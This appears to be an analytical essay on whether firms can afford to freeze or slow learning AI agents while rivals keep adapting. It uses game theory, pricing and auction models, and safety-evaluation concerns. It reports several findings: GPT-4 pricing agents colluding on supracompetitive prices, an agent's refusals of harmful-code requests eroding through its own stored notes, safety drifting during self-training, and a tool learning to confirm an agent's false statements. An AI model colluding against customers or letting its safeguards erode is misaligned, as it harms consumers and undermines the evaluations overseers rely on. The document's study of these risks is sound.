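# Competitive pressure against freezing deployed AI agents unilaterally

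## What freezing a deployed agent means and why a developer would do it

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. It may set prices, write and test code, or handle refunds. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is the company that uses the agent, though one company can be both. Some agents change with experience. When several of them operate in the same market, each agent's changes alter the conditions in which the others learn, and the group can behave in ways that none of the companies intended.

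Freezing is one proposed remedy, in which a firm keeps the parts of its agent that determine behaviour unchanged for a stated period. Slowing is a milder measure, in which the agent keeps updating but less often or in smaller steps than it could. Either measure is unilateral when a firm takes it without assurance that its rivals will do the same.

### How models change today

A model's abilities sit in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most developers of large models train them, freeze the weights, evaluate the result and then deploy it. Fazl Barez illustrates this cycle with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026). The developer trains CodeBot on code up to a cutoff date, fixes its weights, tests it and releases it. Users work with the same CodeBot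 for months while the developer collects feedback, trains a second version, tests it and swaps it in. The product therefore improves in separate steps, never while a user is talking to it.

Anthropic's Claude models are an example of this pattern. According to *Model IDs and versioning*, part of the Claude documentation, each model name refers to one snapshot, and Anthropic never updates the weights or configuration behind that name. A new version gets a new name. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can still change, and these changes occasionally shift its behaviour slightly.

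Developers freeze agents partly for technical reasons. Training a network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated after every piece of user feedback, and that even well-meaning users would probably erase some of its original training over time. Customers also like consistency. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM architect quoted in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, ties trust in current AI to static weights, since what worked yesterday should still work today.

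An agent that updates from use doesn't follow this pattern. In Barez's second version of the story, CodeBot's weights shift whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, so the model in month six differs from the one evaluators tested. Some firms have already moved in this direction. Cursor, which makes coding software, has retrained its agent's model as often as every five hours.

### What there is to freeze

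An agent's behavior depends on more than its weights. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into four parts that can change: the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow. Memory here means files or a database that persist between sessions. Tools are outside programs that the agent can call, some of which it may have written itself, and the workflow is the order in which the system calls models and tools. The prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions, also belongs on this list.

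A firm can hold any of these fixed and leave the others free, so "we froze the agent" is unclear unless the firm says which parts it froze. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, uses a strict definition. An agent's response depends on the input and on an internal state, which includes the conversation so far, stored memories and weights, and the agent is frozen only if that state never changes. By this standard most agents in use are not frozen, because they learn from earlier turns in a conversation, and many also learn across conversations through stored notes.

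Barez instead distinguishes memory from learning, because an operator can delete a harmful document but cannot reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. This distinction is relevant to repairing an agent, but it is a poor guide to whether the agent's behaviour will stay the same. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of programming problems and summarise the strategies that had worked after each round. They then gave it requests for harmful code, once without the summaries and once with them. Although the weights were identical throughout, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the summaries and 54.4% with them, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

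Developers do limit how much their agents adapt, though often by means other than fixing weights. Of the 35 developers of agent products interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), 15 had done so with predetermined actions, responses and output constraints, because they wanted predictable, reproducible behaviour.

### Two agents that learn from each other

Suppose two shops sell lamps that cost nothing to make, and each uses an agent to set its price. Together they sell twelve lamps a day, six each if their prices are equal. For every euro that one shop's price is higher, it loses one sale to the other. If a shop charges *p* and its rival charges *r*, its daily profit is *p*(6 − *p* + *r*), which is largest at *p* = 3 + *r*/2. That price is the shop's best response, the action that earns the most given what the rival is doing.

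Both shops start at 10 euros. Each agent finds that the best response to 10 is 8, so both move to 8. But the best response to 8 is 7, so they move to 7, then to 6.50, and so on down towards 6, where neither gains by moving again. At every step, each agent has chosen the best response to its rival's previous price, which the rival has just changed. This process, in which two or more learning agents each change in response to the others' changes, is called co-adaptation.

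Here co-adaptation is good for shoppers, but it can also hurt them. If both agents learn that a price cut brings a cut in return, they may leave prices at 10, where each shop earns 60 a day instead of 36. Economists call a price supracompetitive when it is above the one-shot competitive level, which is 6 in this market.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) produced supracompetitive prices with real models. They set two GPT-4 agents against each other for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent received the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and the plans and insights it had written down in the previous round. It was told to maximise long-run profit, with no hint that it should avoid competing. The researchers ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each, and both led to supracompetitive prices. Prices were markedly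 lower with the version that mentioned selling more by undercutting the competitor than with the one that emphasised profit.

No weights changed in that experiment. The agents adjusted to each other through the price history and their own notes, so a developer's promise to hold only the weights fixed would not have prevented this. The information the deployer gives the agent also matters. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), some set-ups led to prices near the monopoly level, while others, which used summarised price histories and let agents see rival prices, led to competitive prices.

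### Making one agent slower than the other

If the first shop holds its price at 10 and only the second agent learns, the second agent tries different prices, finds that 8 earns the most, and stays there. It may need hundreds of trials, but the best price does not change while it searches. The first shop changes its price only after the second agent has settled, then holds the new price fixed while the second agent searches again.

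This arrangement is timescale separation. While the fast agent learns, the slow one is in effect part of the scenery, like the rent. And whenever the slow agent comes to move, the fast one has already settled on its best response. The mathematical version uses the learning rate, the number that sets how far an agent's policy moves at each update. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019), the separation holds when the slow player's learning rate, divided by the fast player's, shrinks towards zero as learning goes on. (A Stackelberg game is one in which a leader moves first and a follower replies; here the slow player is the leader.)

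*Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) describes a related method in which all agents keep their policies constant for the same long phase while each estimates its best reply. They then revise their policies together, except that each agent keeps its old policy with some probability, so that they don't all keep changing at once. Arslan and Yüksel proved that this method converges in games where, from any starting point, some sequence of improvements by one agent at a time leads to an equilibrium.

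This approach requires agents to revise their policies on a shared schedule. In *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2023) point out that agents in many decentralised settings cannot agree on one. They show that play still reaches equilibrium with high probability in the same class of games if each agent keeps its learning rate constant, so that old data fade quickly, and retains some reluctance to switch policies. But every agent must run an algorithm of this kind, and nothing obliges a competitor to do so.

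The effect of freezing also depends on the number of competitors. If one of two firms freezes its learning agent, the other firm's agent only has to adapt to fixed behavior, but if one of five firms does so, the remaining four agents are still adapting to one another.

### The harms that freezing could prevent

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, proposes slowing agents down for the sake of stability. It treats a group of adaptive agents as a dynamical system, in which each agent's strategy is a variable that its learning algorithm keeps changing, and lists ways such a system can go wrong.

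Feedback loops are the best-known problem among interacting agents. In the flash crash of May 2010, US stocks lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while automated traders reacted to one another; later studies concluded that the algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Learning can also fail to settle. Q-learning, a standard method that finds the best policy for a single agent under modest conditions, can cycle forever when two agents with partly opposed interests both use it. In simple models, chaos becomes more common as the number of agents grows, though Hammond and colleagues knew of no case among frontier AI systems. Tools and the agents that use them can also adapt to each other. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes a case in which a tool learns to confirm an agent's false statements because the agent then accepts its output more often.

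For the most important systems, Hammond and colleagues suggest limits on the size and frequency of learning updates, or rules on whether different systems may update at the same time. They present these as measures a regulator might have to enforce, and do not suggest that a single firm should adopt them alone.

A separate safety reason for freezing applies even to an agent with no rivals. An evaluation stays valid only while the system that was tested does not change. Barez imagines how CodeBot's evaluation might become invalid without anyone attacking the agent. CodeBot talks with security researchers and becomes better at exploiting software flaws. Users push back when it refuses a request, most of them turn out to have honest purposes, and it gradually becomes less willing to refuse.

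CodeBot is hypothetical, but Shao and colleagues measured something close to this. They trained Qwen2.5 models on coding tasks that the models generated themselves, and tested their safety every 10 steps over 200 steps. The safety scores trended downward, with no attacker involved.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay offers less blunt alternatives to freezing that leave room for learning. The main one is a drift bound, which requires the deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested and triggers a new evaluation if it moves further. Barez also proposes logs of what the model learned, a separation between stable components that carry safety behaviour and plastic ones that learn, and continuous certification in place of a single approval. He concedes that none of these is fully developed.

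Drift bounds work only if a small change in the system makes a small change in its behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that this always holds, since tiny differences grow exponentially in a chaotic system. They would rather have developers design learning mechanisms that stay predictable, with circuit-breakers that pause or undo learning when forecasts of the system's behaviour become unreliable. They admit that these measures are voluntary and that market and reputational pressure will persuade only some developers to adopt them.

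### What a lone freezer stands to lose and to gain

A frozen agent can become less useful because the world changes. CodeBot was trained in January, so its training did not cover a software library released in March. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists other kinds of drift that affect agents, including changes to the outside tools they call and outdated stored memories. The agent may also speed up the drift. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that the harder a system exploits patterns in past data, the faster other people and systems adapt and make those patterns obsolete. In their example, rival booking agents learn to make phantom restaurant reservations, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking.

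Rivals can also study an agent that does not change. Suppose a negotiating agent always gives way after the third refusal. A rival that learns will discover this and can keep refusing three times for as long as the freeze lasts. Being predictable is not always so harmful, however. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, language-model agents facing simple undercutting rules soon learned to set high prices for those rules to follow, which kept prices above cost.

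The firm also forgoes improvements to its agent. A frozen CodeBot makes the same mistake after a hundred corrections, while a competitor's assistant may stop after a few. This loss would occur even if the agent's environment never changed and no rival tried to exploit anything. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that adapt while deployed to have competitive advantages over those that do not, and they list this among the forces that will spread adaptive agents, but they do not estimate the size of the advantage.

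Commitment is one possible gain to set against these costs. If a firm cannot change its behaviour for a time, and its rivals know this, they have to plan around it. In the lamp market, if the first shop stays at 10 and its rival settles at 8, the first shop earns 40 a day. It could earn 49 tomorrow by dropping to 7, but if both agents kept adapting, they would end at 6 and earn 36 each. The first shop therefore earns more in the long run by refusing to move, though its rival earns even more, at 64. The result depends on the kind of market and on the price at which the shop froze. Hammond and colleagues note that others can exploit an inflexible commitment, but that the power to commit, if used carefully, generally strengthens whoever holds it.

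A developer that freezes or slows its agent while its rivals keep adapting theirs may lose more than it gains. If this is usually so, freezing will need an agreement among competitors, a regulator, or market rules that make speed less profitable.

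## Theory: when firms choose how fast their agents learn

A firm that slows its own agent may also change how fast its rival's agent moves. Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026) study both effects in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, using a small market in which two firms each leave their pricing to a learning algorithm. Before the algorithms start, each firm chooses how fast its own will learn, a choice economists call a meta-game. Earlier studies had explored meta-games by simulation, including *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025), which simulated two pricing algorithms, but Askenazi-Golan and colleagues know of no earlier theorems about the choice of learning speed.

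### The pricing game

Each firm can charge a high price or a low one. If both charge the high price, each earns *R* per unit of time, and if both charge the low price, each earns *P*. If their prices differ, the firm with the low price earns *T* and the other earns *S*. The model assumes that *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival charges, but both earn more if both charge the high price than if both charge the low one.

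The two lamp shops fit this pattern if they can only charge 10 or 7 euros. If both charge 10, each earns 60 euros a day, and if both charge 7, each earns 42. A shop that charges 7 while its rival charges 10 earns 63, and the rival earns 30.

Each algorithm holds a probability of charging the high price, *x* for firm 1 and *y* for firm 2. To see how *x* changes, consider what firm 1 gains by charging the low price instead of the high one. If firm 2's price is high, the gain is *T* − *R*. If firm 2's price is low, the gain is *P* − *S*. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues define two quantities from these gains:

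*κ* = *P* − *S*

*δ* = (*T* − *R*) − (*P* − *S*)

Since firm 2 charges the high price with probability *y*, firm 1's expected gain from the low price is *κ* + *δy*. Its algorithm lowers *x* in proportion to that gain, and firm 2's algorithm does the same with *y*:

d*x*/d*t* = −½ *γ*₁(*κ* + *δy*)

d*y*/d*t* = −½ *γ*₂(*κ* + *δx*)

The multipliers *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ are the learning rates. Firms choose these rates, whereas in models of pricing frequency they choose how often they can change prices. The learning method is gradient learning, in which an algorithm always moves in the direction that raises its current profit fastest. The method involves no foresight or threats. Both probabilities fall to zero, so the market ends at the low price whatever rates the firms chose.

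The rates do affect what the firms earn on the way down. Each firm wants to maximise its discounted profit along the whole path:

*V* = *r* ∫ e^(−*rt*) *u*(*t*) d*t*

Here *u*(*t*) is the firm's expected profit at time *t*, and the discount rate *r* is higher for a less patient firm. Multiplying the total by *r* makes *V* a weighted average of profit over time, so it is on the same scale as *R*, *S*, *T* and *P*. Each firm picks one positive learning rate at the start and keeps it.

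### When speed pays and when it backfires

The answer depends on the sign of *δ*. When *δ* is positive, undercutting is more tempting against a high-price rival than against a low-price one, and economists call the firms' moves strategic substitutes. If firm 1 learns faster, it reaches the more profitable low price sooner, which is a direct gain. Its low price also makes undercutting less attractive to firm 2, so firm 2 lowers its price more slowly and firm 1 has more time to undercut it. When *δ* is zero, firm 1's speed does not affect firm 2's path, so only the direct gain remains.

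Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that a firm can always increase its profit by raising its own learning rate, so the meta-game has no equilibrium. If technology sets a maximum speed, both firms choose the maximum.

When *δ* is negative, the moves are strategic complements. A firm now loses most by keeping its price high when its rival's price is already low, so firm 1's price cut leads firm 2 to cut its price sooner. Learning faster still brings firm 1 the direct gain, but it also shortens the time during which firm 2 charges the high price. Beyond some speed, learning even faster reduces firm 1's profit.

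Slow learning can then be an equilibrium, though a negative *δ* is not enough to guarantee one. Write *q* for (*T* − *R*)/(*P* − *S*), which lies between 0 and 1 in this case. The payoffs must satisfy

(*T* − *P*)/(*P* − *S*) > 2(1 − *q*)² / (4*q* − *q*² − 3 − 2 ln *q*)

The numerator on the left, *T* − *P*, is what a low-price firm loses when its rival also lowers its price. The condition therefore requires that loss to be large enough to make hurrying the rival expensive. If the condition holds, and the left side does not equal a particular value (about 2.13) at which the method of proof fails, then for some starting prices both firms can choose the same finite rate and neither gains by deviating.

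The theorem covers only starting prices close to a critical value that depends on the payoffs. If the algorithms start further below that value, very patient firms would each want their own algorithm to learn slightly faster than the other's, and the argument for moderate learning speeds no longer holds.

The equilibrium learning rate is proportional to the discount rate, so firms that are twice as patient learn half as fast. This is because doubling both firms' learning rates and the discount rate makes everything in the model happen twice as fast but changes nothing else. The effect of weaker complementarity, meaning a *δ* closer to zero, depends on the ratio (*T* − *P*)/(*P* − *S*). If the ratio is above 2.13, firms learn slowly mainly to avoid hurrying the rival. Weaker complementarity reduces that danger, so they learn faster. If the ratio is below 2.13, firms learn slowly mainly to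 prolong the high prices. With weaker complementarity, their own high prices hold the rival back less, so they compensate by learning even more slowly.

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues associate negative *δ* with capacity limits, tipping points and loyal customers, but it occurs more widely. In the lamp market, *κ* is 12 and *δ* is −9, and the left side of the condition is 1.75 against a threshold of about 1.58. *δ* in that market always equals minus the square of the gap between the two prices, so any pair of prices gives complements. If two firms with the same kind of linear demand choose quantities instead of prices, *δ* becomes positive and they are in the race for speed.

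### A worked example

The paper's numerical example uses *R* = 8, *S* = −3, *T* = 9 and *P* = −1, which makes *κ* = 2 and *δ* = −1. Both algorithms start with a 0.9 probability of charging the high price, the discount rate is 1, and firm 2's learning rate is 1. Firm 1's probability then falls at a speed of ½ *γ*₁(2 − *y*), where *y* is firm 2's probability. If *γ*₁ is also 1, the speed starts at 0.55 and rises towards 1 as *y* approaches 0, and both firms reach the low price after about 1.2 units of time.

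Askenazi-Golan and colleagues find numerically that firm 1's best rate is about 0.908, slightly slower than its rival's. The paper does not list profits, but solving its equations shows that firm 1's profit barely changes near that rate, from 2.518 at 0.908 to 2.517 at 1. Firm 1 earns less at the extremes. It earns 2.07 with an infinitely fast algorithm, which drops to the low price at once, because firm 2 then follows quickly. It earns 2.18 with an algorithm that never changes its price.

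If firm 2 also picks its best rate, both firms settle at a learning rate of about 0.479. At those rates, the slide takes twice as long and each firm earns about 4.29. The payoffs meet the theorem's condition, with 5 on the left side and 3.67 on the right.

### What happens when one firm freezes

The model only allows learning rates above zero, so it excludes a full freeze. The calculations in this part are not in the paper. They extend its example to that case, with the frozen agent's probability of charging the high price held permanently at 0.9.

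If both firms freeze, nothing ever changes. Both prices are high with probability 0.81, each of the two mixed cases has probability 0.09, and both prices are low with probability 0.01. Each firm's expected profit is therefore

0.81 × 8 + 0.09 × (−3) + 0.09 × 9 + 0.01 × (−1) = 7.01

If only firm 1 freezes, firm 2's probability *y* falls at a constant rate of 0.55 and reaches zero after about 1.64 units of time. Firm 1's profit at each moment is 10.9*y* − 2.8, so it falls from 7.01 to −2.8 and stays there. Its discounted average is 2.18. Firm 2 earns 8 − 1.1*y* at each moment, which averages 7.50. If both firms adapt at rate 1, each earns 2.52.

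| | Firm 2 freezes | Firm 2 adapts |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 freezes** | 7.01 each | Firm 1: 2.18, firm 2: 7.50 |
| **Firm 1 adapts** | Firm 1: 7.50, firm 2: 2.18 | 2.52 each |

These four profits form a prisoner's dilemma of their own. Adapting raises firm 1's profit from 7.01 to 7.50 if firm 2 freezes, and from 2.18 to 2.52 if firm 2 adapts. Each firm therefore adapts whatever it expects the other to do, and both earn 2.52 instead of the 7.01 they would earn if both froze. Neither can reach the better outcome by freezing alone, and a promise to freeze would need enforcement because each firm would want to break it.

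But the better outcome benefits only the firms, at their customers' expense. They earn 7.01 because both keep charging the high price 81% of the time, forever, whereas two adapting agents bring the price down and leave it there. In this market, an agreement to freeze would have much the same effect as an agreement to keep prices up. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues similarly warn that when learning is slow, a competition authority that checks only where prices will finally settle would miss the profits firms make by delaying the fall.

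How much a firm loses by freezing alone depends heavily on *δ*. Raising *T* from 9 to 12 makes undercutting a high-price rival more rewarding and raises *δ* to 2. Two frozen firms then earn 7.28 each and two adapting firms earn 1.09 each. If only one firm freezes, it earns −0.75 and its rival earns 10.00. A firm facing an adapting rival therefore loses 1.84 by freezing, up from 0.33. Part of the increase arises because the larger gain from undercutting steepens the rival's gradient, so the rival moves to the low price faster.

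In the original example, shortening the freeze can reverse the result. A firm that holds its agent at 0.9 for half a unit of time and then lets it learn at rate 1 earns 2.61, compared with 2.52 if it adapts from the start. A pause of one unit earns 2.56. Only pauses longer than about 1.2 units, roughly the length of the entire slide when both agents adapt, earn less than adapting from the start. An early pause helps because it keeps the rival's incentive to cut prices weak while profits are still high. So with complements, a firm can sometimes afford a short freeze alone, but not a permanent one. When *δ* is above zero, a pause of any length lowers the firm's profit, because it keeps the firm at the worse price and also speeds up the rival.

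### Zero-sum games and settled markets

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues announce two further results from ongoing work, without proofs. The first is that near any stable equilibrium, firms always prefer to learn faster. If so, learning slowly helps a firm only during a long descent from high prices, and two firms already close to the competitive price have no reason to do it. The second is that in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, each side always wants to learn faster, which leads to an arms race.

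The zero-sum result fits older theory. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so whoever has to show a coin first loses. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) uses the general form of this argument: in a zero-sum game, a player never does worse by moving second than by moving first, and does strictly better if the game has no equilibrium. A player that updates more often than its opponent in effect moves second, so freezing an agent lets any opponent that keeps updating move second.

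Biologists have found a similar divide. When two species help each other, the one that evolves more slowly can end up with the larger share of the benefits, which biologists call the Red King effect. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* cites a prediction that fast evolution always helps when one species lives at the other's expense, though in its own numerical examples either predator or prey can be ahead. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) shows that even between partners, the advantage can pass from the slow species to the fast one, or back, when the model includes rewards or when the partners' payoffs are unequal.

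In auctions, a small change in the rules can determine whether learning faster is an advantage. *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (Xu, Yachbes and Zhang, 2026) tested pairs of bidding algorithms competing for an item worth 1 to each of them, in 100 runs of 1,000 rounds. One algorithm learned quickly. The other consisted of many copies of the first with the feedback divided among them, so it initially learned roughly 20 times more slowly.

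In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the loser's bid, two slow algorithms earned 0.10 each per round. When a fast algorithm faced a slow one, the fast one earned 0.41 and the slow one 0.01. Two fast algorithms earned 0.02 each, so the choice of speed was again a prisoner's dilemma. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, two slow algorithms earned 0.14 each, a mixed pair 0.11 each and two fast ones 0.07 each, so a bidder did better with the slow algorithm whichever one its rival used.

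The two algorithms differ in more than speed, so comparing them does not isolate its effect. But when Xu and colleagues raised the slow algorithm's learning rate until it seemed to be the faster of the two, it gained the advantage in the second-price auction, at 0.16 against 0.03. Speed therefore seems to explain most of the gap in that auction.

Xu and colleagues also tried a coordination game, in which both players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. The fast algorithm earned 0.70 and the slow one 0.36, because the fast one settled early on its preferred choice and the slow one adjusted to match. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues likewise expect the choice of learning rates in coordination games to help determine which equilibrium the players reach.

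### How far the argument carries

The freeze table rests on several simplifications, and some of them bear directly on whether a real developer could freeze alone.

The model has only two firms, whereas Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 gradient learners that all play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one another. Each learner has one probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated and another for after the other player defected. When every learner had a learning rate of 0.2, they all ended up defecting. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population settled on generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that returns cooperation and forgives some defections, and payoffs came close to the best the group could achieve.

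The outcome depended on the slow learners. In every run, the population first lost its willingness to forgive. After that, cooperating was worthwhile only if enough players still returned cooperation. The slow learners still did, because their strategies had not yet changed much. If cooperation means charging a high price, a few slow-learning firms could keep prices high in a market that would become competitive if all firms learned equally fast.

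Unlike the pricing algorithms, Wolfe and Plotkin's learners can respond to what the other player just did, so this is more than the pricing model with extra firms. It also concerns how the whole population fares. A firm deciding whether to slow down would want to know if it would earn more than its faster neighbours, which a good outcome for the group does not show.

The model also assumes that firms know all four payoffs and the rival's learning rate, which they need to work out the sign of *δ*. This is unrealistic in new markets. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026) models firms that may not know they have competitors and treat the effects of other firms' actions as random noise. Such a firm would account for the direct gain from learning faster but not the loss from hurrying its rival. This ignorance probably makes firms choose to learn faster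 than the model predicts.

Another simplification is that each firm sets its learning rate once. In practice, a rival could notice a freeze and respond. In the worked example, a firm that freezes permanently against a rival learning at the equilibrium rate of 0.479 earns 4.23, about 1% less than the 4.29 it would earn by learning at that rate itself. But the rival can't speed up a frozen agent's learning, so it no longer has any reason to learn slowly itself. As the rival speeds up, its profit approaches 8 and the frozen firm's approaches −2.8. A lone freeze in this market is therefore safe only if the rival doesn't find out or can't react.

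Firms can change the kind of algorithm they use as well as its speed. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) recounts an argument by den Boer and colleagues that if a rival can exploit a Q-learning algorithm while it is still training, rational firms will do so, and firms may then not choose Q-learning in equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to the gradient learners here. A pair of moderate learning rates is stable against other learning rates but may not be stable against a more sophisticated algorithm.

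Patience matters too, because a slow learner gains only from the profits it makes while profits are still falling. In *Evolution of boundedly rational learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025) instead compare learners by their long-run average payoffs. Their learners differ in how strongly they favour the strategy with the higher payoff when they have a chance to switch, which is related to learning speed but not the same. The more responsive learner wins in prisoner's dilemmas, but limited responsiveness often does best in some other games, including ones where the players need to coordinate.

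Costs and demand stay constant and only the two agents change, so the low price remains the right one, and an agent that has found it never needs to learn again. If demand drifted, an agent that had stopped learning would fall out of date, which would add to the losses in the table.

Finally, the model assigns no safety cost to learning. If learning had such a cost and the firm had to bear it, the dilemma could disappear. In the worked example, an expected cost of more than 0.49 per unit of time, about 7% of what two frozen firms earn, would make freezing the better choice whatever the rival did. Between 0.33 and 0.49, each firm would want to do the opposite of the other, so one would freeze and the other would adapt. With *T* at 12, the threshold for freezing to be better whatever the rival did would be 2.72, or 37% of the jointly frozen profit. Harms to outsiders do not affect a firm's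 choice unless a law or contract makes the firm pay for them.

### Which AI markets resemble which case

Matching real markets to these cases takes some judgement, partly because today's agents rarely have a single learning rate. Some agents, like the GPT-4 pricing agents of Fish and colleagues, adapt through their own notes. Their closest equivalent to a learning rate is how often they are allowed to revise those notes and how far their prices are allowed to move each time.

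Agents that set prices for similar but not identical products, such as hotel rooms or household goods, probably face strategic complements. A firm in such a market could slow its agent at little cost, and perhaps profit from pausing it for a while, though possibly at customers' expense. Agents that decide how much to supply, such as how much electricity to generate or computing capacity to offer, face something closer to strategic substitutes, where every delay costs the slower firm. Short-term trading, fraud and its detection, and attack and defence in computer security are nearly zero-sum, and freezing an agent alone is most dangerous there. For bidding agents, the effect of a freeze may depend on the auction format.

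Coding assistants and customer-service agents fit none of these cases well. Their developers compete mainly on quality, and learning improves the product instead of lowering its price. A developer that freezes such an agent has no high price to protect, and if the rival's product keeps improving, both the developer and its customers lose.

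## Theory: staying fixed against a faster rival

In the last section's example, the frozen agent kept whatever behaviour it had when the freeze began. A firm can instead choose which behaviour to freeze. Rivals then have to plan around that behaviour, so a firm that anticipates their responses when choosing it can earn more than it would by adapting.

Economists study this with leader-follower (Stackelberg) models, in which the leader picks the action that earns it the most once the follower has replied. A well-informed leader earns at least as much as it would if both sides kept adapting until they reached an equilibrium, because it could always commit to its equilibrium action. How much the leader gains, and whether the follower gains too, depends on what the firms compete over.

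### Committing to a price or to a quantity

Suppose two firms with no costs sell similar products. A firm that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells 1 − *p* + 0.5*r*, so its best response is *p* = 0.5 + 0.25*r*. If both firms keep adapting, their prices settle at 0.667 and each earns 0.444. If firm 1 commits first, it knows that firm 2 will reply with 0.5 + 0.25*p*, so firm 1's profit is

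*p*(1 − *p* + 0.5(0.5 + 0.25*p*)) = *p*(1.25 − 0.875*p*)

Firm 1's profit is largest at a price of 0.714, and firm 2 responds by charging 0.679. Firm 1 then earns 0.446 and firm 2 earns 0.460. Commitment raises firm 1's profit by less than half a percent and firm 2's by almost 4%, because firm 1 bears the cost of keeping prices up while firm 2 benefits from the higher price and slightly undercuts it.

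Now suppose the firms choose quantities, and the market price is 1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂. If both adapt, each sells 0.333 and earns 0.111. If firm 1 commits to selling 0.5, firm 2's best response is to sell only 0.25, because selling more would lower the price enough to reduce its profit. Firm 1's profit rises to 0.125, and firm 2's falls to 0.0625.

Freezing pays in quantity competition only if the firm freezes at a large enough quantity. This explains why the slower firm lost out in quantity competition in the learning-rate model, where slow agents stay longer at the cooperative action, which in a quantity game means selling little. For example, if firm 1 freezes its quantity at 0.25, half of what a monopolist would sell, firm 2 expands to 0.375 and firm 1 earns only 0.094.

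The freeze must also be hard to undo. Once firm 2 has cut its quantity to 0.25, firm 1 could raise its profit from 0.125 to 0.141 by cutting its own to 0.375. If firm 2 expects that, it has no reason to cut to 0.25. A developer that can lift a freeze whenever it likes has therefore made no commitment, unless its rivals have reason to believe it won't.

### What happens when demand changes

The committed firm in these examples chose its price or quantity for the market as it was. If the first number in the demand formula then rises from 1 to 1.2 in the price game, firm 1 still charges 0.714 and firm 2 replies with 0.779. Firm 1 earns 0.625, less than the 0.640 it would earn if both firms had adapted or the 0.643 it would earn with a newly chosen commitment.

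| Competition | Demand | Frozen firm earns | Flexible rival earns | Each earns if both adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.8 | 0.268 | 0.335 | 0.284 |
| Price | 1.0 | 0.446 | 0.460 | 0.444 |
| Price | 1.2 | 0.625 | 0.606 | 0.640 |
| Quantity | 0.8 | 0.075 | 0.023 | 0.071 |
| Quantity | 1.0 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.111 |
| Quantity | 1.2 | 0.175 | 0.123 | 0.160 |

When demand rises in the price game, the frozen firm's outdated price is too low, which hurts the rival more than it hurts the frozen firm. When demand falls, the outdated price is too high, and the rival profits by undercutting it.

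In price competition, once demand has risen by about 7% or fallen by about 6%, the frozen firm does worse than it would if both firms had adapted. Its losses are modest at first, at about 2% after a 20% rise in demand and 6% after a 20% fall. In quantity competition, the frozen firm keeps its advantage until demand has risen by 50% or fallen by 25%.

### Unequal speeds as an equilibrium

Most firms change their prices eventually, but some do so much less often than others. Brown and MacKay (2019) observed such differences among online retailers and modeled them in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*. In their main example, a firm with no costs sells 1 − *p* + *r*, where *p* is its own price and *r* is its rival's, and each firm can update its price either once or twice per period. The slow firm's price is the only thing about it that stays fixed between updates, and the model doesn't limit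 what the firm learns.

Suppose firm 1 is slow and firm 2 is fast. Firm 1 picks its price *p*₁ to maximise

(1 − *α*)π₁(*p*₁, *p*₂) + *α*π₁(*p*₁, *R*₂(*p*₁))

where π₁ is firm 1's profit, *R*₂ is firm 2's best response and *α* is the weight on the part of the period after firm 2 has had a chance to reply. During the first part, firm 1 takes firm 2's price as given. During the second, it knows that firm 2 will match part of any price cut, so cutting is less attractive. With *α* at one half, firm 1 charges 1.2 and firm 2 charges 1.1, whereas both would charge 1 if they had the same speed.

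| | Firm 2 slow | Firm 2 fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 slow** | 1 each | Firm 1: 1.08, firm 2: 1.21 |
| **Firm 1 fast** | Firm 1: 1.21, firm 2: 1.08 | 1 each |

Either firm would pay up to 21% of its profit to become fast if both are slow, and up to 8% to become slow if both are fast. There are therefore two equilibria, each with one fast firm and one slow firm. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma in the last section, a firm whose rival is already fast does better by staying slow, even without an agreement. The benefit grows with the gap in speed. If firm 2 can reply instantly, firm 1 earns 1.125 and firm 2 earns 1.5625.

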